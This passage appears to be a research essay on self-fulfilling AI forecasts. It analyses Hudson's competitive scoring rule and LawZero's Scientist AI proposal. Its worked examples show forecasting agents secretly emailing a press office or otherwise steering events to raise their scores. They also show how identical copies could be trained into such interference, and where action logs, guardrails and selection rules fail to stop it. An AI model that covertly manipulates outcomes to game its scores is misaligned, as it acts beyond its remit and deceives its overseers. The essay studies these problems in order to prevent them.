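Hudson calls the principal's reaction "the causal pathway by which a prediction affects outcomes". Separate forecasts for each action block that pathway only if the actions are specific enough. For example, if a diner asks about restaurants but not dishes, forecasters can still influence what she orders. Hudson shows that the principal can search a long list of options by repeatedly choosing between halves of it, so 1,000 options take about ten comparisons. But even a complete list of the principal's actions leaves out the forecasters' own actions.

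This example extends Hudson's analysis and is not from his paper. Suppose two agents forecast the even-chance question about the open letter. One secretly emails the press office, which raises the chance to 90 percent, and reports 0.9. The other doesn't know about the email and reports 0.5. Their expected Brier scores are 0.91 and 0.75, so under Hudson's rule the first agent gains the difference, 0.16 on average. If the second agent knows about the email and its effect, both report 0.9 and the gain is zero.

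Competition removes the reward for effects that both forecasters can foresee. It still rewards secret actions, because they give an agent information its rival lacks. If an agent secretly moves an event's chance from q to q′ while its rival still reports q, the agent gains (q′ − q)².

| Chance before and after the secret action | Gain under the Brier score alone | Gain over an unaware rival |
|---|---|---|
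| 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 to 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 to 0.10 | 0 | 0.64 |

Competition does not change the reward for secretly steering an event that has an even chance of happening. When one outcome is more likely, competition reduces the reward for making that outcome more certain and increases the reward for steering toward the unlikely one.

A reader of Hudson's forum post, harsimony, asks whether competing forecasters might try to make the world less predictable (*All of harsimony's Comments + Replies*). Hudson answers that this would hurt all of them equally and so cancel out. That is correct if they all know about the change. But in the table's third row, one agent secretly lowers a 90 percent chance to 50 percent. Its own expected score falls to 0.75, while its rival's falls to 0.59.

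The second question is about bribing a presidential favourite to drop out. Hudson concedes in his reply to harsimony that a forecaster able to do this could gain, which limits his claim to systems that can only predict.

Hudson also cites *AI safety via market making*, a proposal in which one model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of a procedure. A second model writes text meant to move the person's opinion as far as possible from that prediction, so the first does well only by learning to anticipate what the second will write. Both models work on one person's opinion through text, whereas a forecaster with general tools has many more ways to surprise its rival.

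### Rivals that are copies of one model

To deal with private information in practice, Hudson suggests using two dropout versions of the same model. He notes on Manifund that they have access to identical information. This is true when both receive the same input, but two copies with separate email accounts may soon have different information.

Suppose each copy emails the press office with probability m and cannot see what the other has done. One email raises the chance of an answer from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second adds nothing. A copy that has sent an email reports 0.9, while a copy that has not reports 0.5 + 0.4m, because the other may have sent one with probability m. If only one copy has sent an email, that copy beats the other by 0.16(1 − m)².

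A copy gains this amount by sending an email if its twin has not sent one, and avoids losing it if its twin has. Sending one therefore improves its score by 0.16(1 − m)² either way. This advantage is 0.16 if the copies never send emails, 0.04 if they send them half the time, and zero only if both always send them. Training could push identical models to always send emails. Each model's expected score would then be zero, the same as if neither had interfered, but the company would have received two emails.

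Deducting points for emails would only partly reduce this. If each email lost the sender 0.01 points, the advantage of sending one would equal the deduction when m is 0.75, so each copy would still send emails three quarters of the time. The deduction would have to reach 0.16 points to stop the emails completely.

The two forecasts could instead come from a single session. One agent would do all the research and send any messages, and two dropout versions of the model would then read the full record and forecast. Both would read about the email, so neither could gain from it. But both would also read all the research findings, so this score would not reward the agent for researching well. A developer would need to reward the research separately, for example by having another model grade it without access to the outcome.

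### Sharing the record of tool calls

Separate agents could exchange logs of every tool call before they forecast. This would help even if the rival understood a secret action imperfectly, because the acting agent's gain depends on the square of the rival's error. If the rival reads about the email and raises its forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, the sender's gain falls from 0.16 to 0.01.

The logs must be complete, and the rival must read them before it forecasts. A developer can automatically record an email that an agent sends, but the log may not show that the recipient will phone the chief executive. An agent could also act after its rival has forecast, so both agents need to finish using their tools before either submits a forecast.

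Metaculus already requires some disclosure in its bot tournaments. In spring 2026, bots had to post a comment explaining their reasoning with each forecast, and their makers had to let Metaculus inspect the code. But a bot's explanation might leave out an email it sent, and its code might show only that it could send one. An automatic log of the bot's actions would be better evidence.

Sharing every tool call creates the same problem as sharing a session. An agent that finds a decisive article would have to give it to its rival, so it would gain nothing from the search. The developer could instead keep searches private and share only the calls that might change something outside the agent, such as messages, posts and purchases. An agent would then still gain from better research, but not from an email whose effects its rival could predict. Messages that ask for information are harder to handle.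 If the log showed only the question to the press office, the sender would still benefit from knowing the reply, including anything its own message had prompted the company to write.

Even with a perfect log, Hudson's rule removes only the reward for interfering. An agent that sends the email anyway loses nothing, so a developer who wants to discourage it would have to add a penalty, and could use the same log as evidence.

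### Forecasting before acting

A developer could also collect both forecasts before either agent acts. If one agent then has a forecast of p and the other has a forecast of r, the first scores 2(p − r) more if the event happens than if it does not. If both reported the same probability, such as 0.5, neither has a stake in the result. A lone forecaster with a Brier score, like the engineer, has a stake after any forecast other than 0.5.

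The protection disappears if an agent plans ahead. It can report 0.9 while its rival reports 0.5, send the email afterwards and gain the same 0.16 as before. Even an honest disagreement gives the two agents reasons to interfere in opposite directions. If one reports 0.6 and the other 0.5, the first scores 0.2 points more if the event happens than if it does not, and the reverse is true for the second.

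To prevent this, the developer would have to give the agents read-only tools for research, collect their forecasts, and then block them from sending messages or trading until the question resolves. This is easy for a question about tomorrow's temperature, but a personal assistant asked about an election six months away would be unable to send email until then.

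## The Scientist AI proposal: training that ignores the effects of predictions

Hudson's rule still scores each forecast against what happens afterwards, so an agent can gain by surprising its rival. Another approach is to keep every effect of a forecast out of the training. LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is using this approach to develop a system called Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a system trained this way can predict the effects of its own forecasts without preferring any of those effects.

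### Records, Predictor and surrounding code

The design starts with a fixed dataset that separates facts from claims. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven theorem. A *communication act* records that a particular source said something, with the place and date. The dataset stores most text as communication acts. If a press officer tells a newspaper on Monday that her company will answer an open letter by Friday, the dataset records that she said so, which is true even if the company never answers.

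A neural network called the Predictor then learns to give the probability that one statement is true, given others. Its target is a *Bayesian posterior*, which is built from a prior. The prior spreads belief over many possible causal explanations of the world and favours shorter ones. The posterior gives more weight to explanations that account well for the dataset. Nobody can calculate it exactly for so many statements, so the Predictor approximates it. The training loss, which measures the Predictor's error, is zero only if the Predictor matches the posterior on every question.

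A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for the records. When someone makes a claim, one of the explanations it proposes must be that the claim is true. The Predictor therefore has to estimate how likely the company is to answer the letter, and a user can ask that directly instead of asking what a person would say about it.

Ordinary code, called the *scaffold*, surrounds the Predictor. It runs searches and other tools, sends questions to the Predictor and controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would increase the chance of harms that the designers have specified. If the estimated increase reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues call this check the *guardrail*.

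### What training may not use

*Consequence-invariant training* is training in which no signal depends on what happens in the world because the system's predictions were deployed. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the loss, to each update of the network and to the choice between saved versions of it. The rule forbids a developer to:

- reward or penalise the Predictor for what followed its forecasts, even if the reward is for accuracy
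- choose between versions by the errors they made after deployment
- favour a version because of the effects that its forecasts are expected to have
- feed the effects of its forecasts back into the same training run.

The Predictor may still learn about the consequences of forecasts. Training can penalise it for misjudging what would follow a forecast of a bank run, but cannot reward it for giving a forecast that leads to a more convenient future. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio explains that this restriction also applies to rewards for future accuracy, because a system trained on them could lie now to obtain more computing power or make the world simpler to predict.

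Bengio and colleagues also express the idea as a mathematical symmetry. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any published chance of "up" between 25 and 75 percent becomes the actual chance. A Predictor could pull the number towards 10 by forecasting a 75 percent chance of "up" when the number is below 10 and a 25 percent chance when it is above. A mirror-image Predictor would pull the number towards −10. Past data give no reason to treat up and down differently, so the training process must treat these two Predictors alike, and the ideal posterior pulls the number towards neither value.

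Bengio and colleagues point out that the mirror symmetry allows a pull towards zero, because that pull is its own mirror image. For the same reason, it allows a Predictor that forecasts a 75 percent chance of "up" whenever the number is above zero and 25 percent whenever it is below. Away from zero, this Predictor would expect a Brier score of 0.8125 at each step, compared with 0.75 for always forecasting 50 percent. The symmetry alone would therefore not stop a developer from rewarding predictability, but the rule against using outcomes after deployment would. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the rule and the mathematical definition to future work, and acknowledge that the symmetry is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

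### A published forecast as an intervention

If voters trust an AI's forecast enough to vote for the predicted winner, a forecast of victory for either candidate could come true. Scientist AI divides this problem between the Predictor and the surrounding code. The Predictor estimates how likely an event would be if the code published a given forecast, such as 60 percent. It treats the published number as an *intervention*, meaning something set from outside that can affect the future but gives no evidence about the past. The code then searches for a fixed point, which is a forecast that equals the Predictor's estimate of the event's probability if that forecast were published.

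For the newspaper's bank, the code would find fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. Bengio and colleagues require it to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. They suggest, for example, choosing the lowest predicted chance of harm, which here is 10 percent. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, mentions a rule that ignores consequences and picks the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the forecast closest to 50 percent, the code would publish 60 percent and leave the bank in much greater danger than necessary.

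Sometimes no fixed point exists, as with the Covid forecast and social distancing. The code may then publish the forecast with the smallest error. In the Covid case that forecast is exactly 50 percent, which does not trigger distancing, so the outbreak is certain.

The guardrail could catch some of these cases. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 10 percent if the newspaper publishes nothing and 90 percent if it publishes the highest fixed point. Publication would raise the log-odds of a run from −2.2 to 2.2, so the code would withhold the forecast unless its threshold were very lax. But the guardrail checks only for the harms on the designers' list, so it would probably release a forecast that embarrassed a company into answering a letter.

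All of this depends on answering the what-if questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small cases in which forecasts affect events and adding the results to the dataset.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training might still produce a harmful Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. Their main theorem states that, at every step of training,

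chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The Predictors that random initialisation can produce can be grouped into bands, each containing Predictors with nearly the same loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. For example, if R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

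The proof is that the chance that the Predictor is dangerous is at most C_bad times R_shell within each band, so the same limit holds on average over all the bands. It is harder to show that the two factors are small.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rarity of dangerous Predictors with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose harming 100 users requires the guardrail to pass 100 dangerous replies to each. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. Bengio and colleagues use this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. In a real network, one mistaken belief about depression could cause thousands of these errors at once.

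| What has to be true | What Bengio and colleagues say about it |
|---|---|
| R_shell is small | Serious harm needs many errors that fit together, and most patterns of error do not |
| C_bad is small | Training contains no signal that points towards harm, so only accidental correlations could favour dangerous Predictors |
| An ideal Predictor's guardrail keeps total risk within the limit | Developers must check or assume this, because many small permitted risks could add up |
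| The Predictor understands factual questions in fields where the data are mostly claims | One underlying fact can explain many claims, which favours the intended meaning |

None of these conditions has been proven. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly calculate either factor in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Danger in the bound is also defined by the posterior, so the bound can miss a hazard that the dataset does not reveal.

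The theorem is meant for harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. Much of the steering in earlier cases took a single act, such as an email to a press office or a brief change to a thermometer reading. The proposal protects against such small acts mainly by not rewarding them in training.

### Where the tools go

The Predictor only outputs probabilities, so it cannot email the press office, but the surrounding code might. Bengio and colleagues permit tools that help the Predictor approximate the posterior on the question it is asked. The Predictor may use the results only as evidence, and the effects of the tool calls must not train it to steer events. If a learned component chooses the tool calls, a call should count as successful when it reduces the training loss, not when it achieves something in the world.

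Steering could return under a different measure of success. If the code valued each tool call by how certain it made the final forecast, it would rate the email to the press office as highly as an excellent search. If success instead means approximating the posterior, the email gets no credit merely for changing the event, because the target is the probability that the evidence supports.

The Predictor could also help the code recognise steering. Before sending the email, the code could use the Predictor to estimate how likely an answer would be with and without the email. If the estimates were 90 and 50 percent, the code could block the email. Bengio and colleagues do not propose this particular check, but a developer could add influence over the forecast event to the guardrail's list of harms.

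The theorem covers only the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude the safety of agents built on top of it, which LawZero describes as a direction of its current research. If a developer kept rewriting the surrounding code to improve its live scores, the code could end up sending emails that determine the answers to forecasting questions in advance. The Predictor would remain honest and would correctly forecast the events that the code had arranged.

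*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an independent critique, argues that the wider Scientist AI programme's guarantee applies to a Predictor without such code around it, and that keeping such code out is a governance commitment. Auditing the code may be easier than auditing a neural network, but somebody has to do it each time the code changes.

### Live scores and the choice of model

Training on live outcomes, as FutureWorld does, breaks the consequence-invariance rule. Replayed questions fit the rule better because their outcomes are already fixed. Bengio agreed when the interviewer from 80,000 Hours suggested making an existing model more like Scientist AI by having it predict past events from earlier data.

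Choosing models by a live leaderboard also breaks the rule if the choice is part of training, because the rule lets developers compare saved versions only by measures calculated from the fixed dataset. If a developer enters 20 versions in a live tournament and keeps the winner, later events determine which version is kept, even if no version learns from its score.

This selection can reward steering in a tournament where the models can send messages or where people read their forecasts, because a model can then rise in the ranking by changing the events. If the models can only read an archive and the organisers keep all forecasts secret until the questions resolve, a model has no way to influence the events, so the selection breaks the wording of the rule but creates little danger.

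A little steering could decide which agent ranks higher. If an agent secretly raised the probability of one in every 20 events from 50 to 90 percent, its average Brier score would improve by 0.008. The gap between Afifi and colleagues' trained agent and Claude Opus 4.5 was only 0.002.

Choosing the best of 20 versions can make a rare trait at most 20 times as likely as choosing at random. But if a developer builds 20 new versions from each month's winner, the limit after a year is 20 to the power of 12, or about 4 quadrillion. The actual factor would be far below that limit unless the trait almost always decided which version won. The theorem would still have to include the actual factor in C_bad, and a leaderboard that rewarded steering would systematically increase it.

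A leaderboard can have the same effect even if no developer uses it in training. If customers buy whichever forecaster ranks first, and companies build their next models from the ones that sell, the market selects for forecasters that rank well. The rule that Bengio and colleagues propose applies to a single training process, so it doesn't cover selection by the market.

Giving up live tests has a drawback, because live questions have no known answers that developers could fit their models to. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most of the open models his team examined did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything, which suggests that their developers had fitted them to those benchmarks. Tournaments with secret forecasts and read-only tools would keep most of the benefit of live questions without rewarding influence.

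### When effects become data

Bengio and colleagues allow the observed effects of forecasts into a larger dataset for later training. Suppose one Predictor publishes a 90 percent chance of a bank run and the run follows. The next Predictor's dataset records both the forecast and the run. It can learn from these records that such forecasts cause runs, but its training doesn't reward it for causing one. The first Predictor isn't rewarded either, because its training is already over.

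This procedure resembles the repeated retraining that Oesterheld and colleagues studied, which can settle on a bad fixed point. Scientist AI should be able to avoid this if it correctly separates the effect of a forecast from the event's other causes. To do that, it needs records of which forecast readers saw. If the records omit the 90 percent forecast, the next Predictor may infer that the bank was weak all along.

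A slower feedback loop arises if somebody compares successive generations of forecasters by their results. Suppose a developer runs two forecasting services in different countries, retrains each one every year on local events, and after five years closes the service with the larger errors. A service whose forecasts have made its readers more predictable is more likely to survive. The developer's choice therefore rewards influence, even though each training run ignored the effects of predictions. Krueger and colleagues saw something similar when they added selection between learners to ordinary training.

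The theorem does not cover this loop because it applies to one training run at a time. It assumes that a Predictor's forecasts did not cause any of its training data, and it treats the influence of earlier Predictors as part of the past. A developer could break the loop by comparing services only on old questions that neither had influenced.

### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues consider the worry that a network could develop goals that its training never rewarded. They reply that the bound applies to a Predictor's dangerous errors whatever their cause, including a hidden goal. The strength of this reply depends on the arguments that R_shell and C_bad are small.

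A network might also encode information that its answers do not reveal, a problem researchers call *eliciting latent knowledge*. Scientist AI partly addresses this by having the Explainer give reasons in ordinary language. The Predictor assigns each reason a probability, and training penalises probabilities that contradict one another. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could still encode information that it cannot express in words.

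Another objection is that a system that never acts will fall behind one that runs experiments. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an independent response to an earlier version of the proposal, goes further, arguing that learning what causes what requires either action or prior assumptions about causes. Bengio answers in the interview that the Predictor can learn from records of what any person or machine did and what followed. The surrounding code could also propose experiments, subject to the guardrail.

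That answer is weakest for the effects of the Predictor's own forecasts. Before the Predictor is first released, there are no data on how people react to its forecasts, so it would have to extrapolate from how they react to polls, markets and other forecasters. The best evidence would come from publishing its forecasts and recording what happened, so it would be hard to do without the later datasets.

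*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also warns that an honest answer can be dangerous. If someone asked the system how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do the work. The guardrail could withhold this plan if its designers had listed this danger. But the safety argument does not cover people who deliberately misuse honest answers.

### From the 2025 proposal to a working system

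An earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), presented Scientist AI without equations. It described a world model that generates theories and a separate component that uses them to answer questions. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, it suggested making predictions for an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no effect.

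Predicting what would happen if nobody saw the forecast gives the system no reason to steer, but the forecast can be wrong once it is published. If a motorway has an 80 percent chance of congestion when nobody sees a forecast, publishing "80 percent" may send enough drivers elsewhere to reduce the chance to 50 percent. In the 2026 design, the system instead predicts what would happen after publication. This can make the published forecast accurate, but somebody then has to write the rule for choosing between fixed points, which are forecasts that would be accurate once published.

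The 2026 paper also adds the formal definition of consequence-invariance and the safety bound. Bengio had already presented the idea behind R_shell in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, arguing that agentic predictors are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors.

No complete Scientist AI is known to exist. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and it gives requirements for separating facts from claims but no finished method. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. *Latent Coherence* (2026) studies existing language models, which have not had this training. It examines a related property, whether the models' direct estimate of an event's probability matches the one they would get by averaging over possible explanations.

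Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his team plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to fine-tune larger existing models, which costs much less but loses the mathematical guarantee. Both experiments would measure honesty and capability. To test for steering, the team could give a Scientist AI and a model trained on live outcomes the same surrounding code and email tool, then compare how often each one changed harmless events it was asked to predict.
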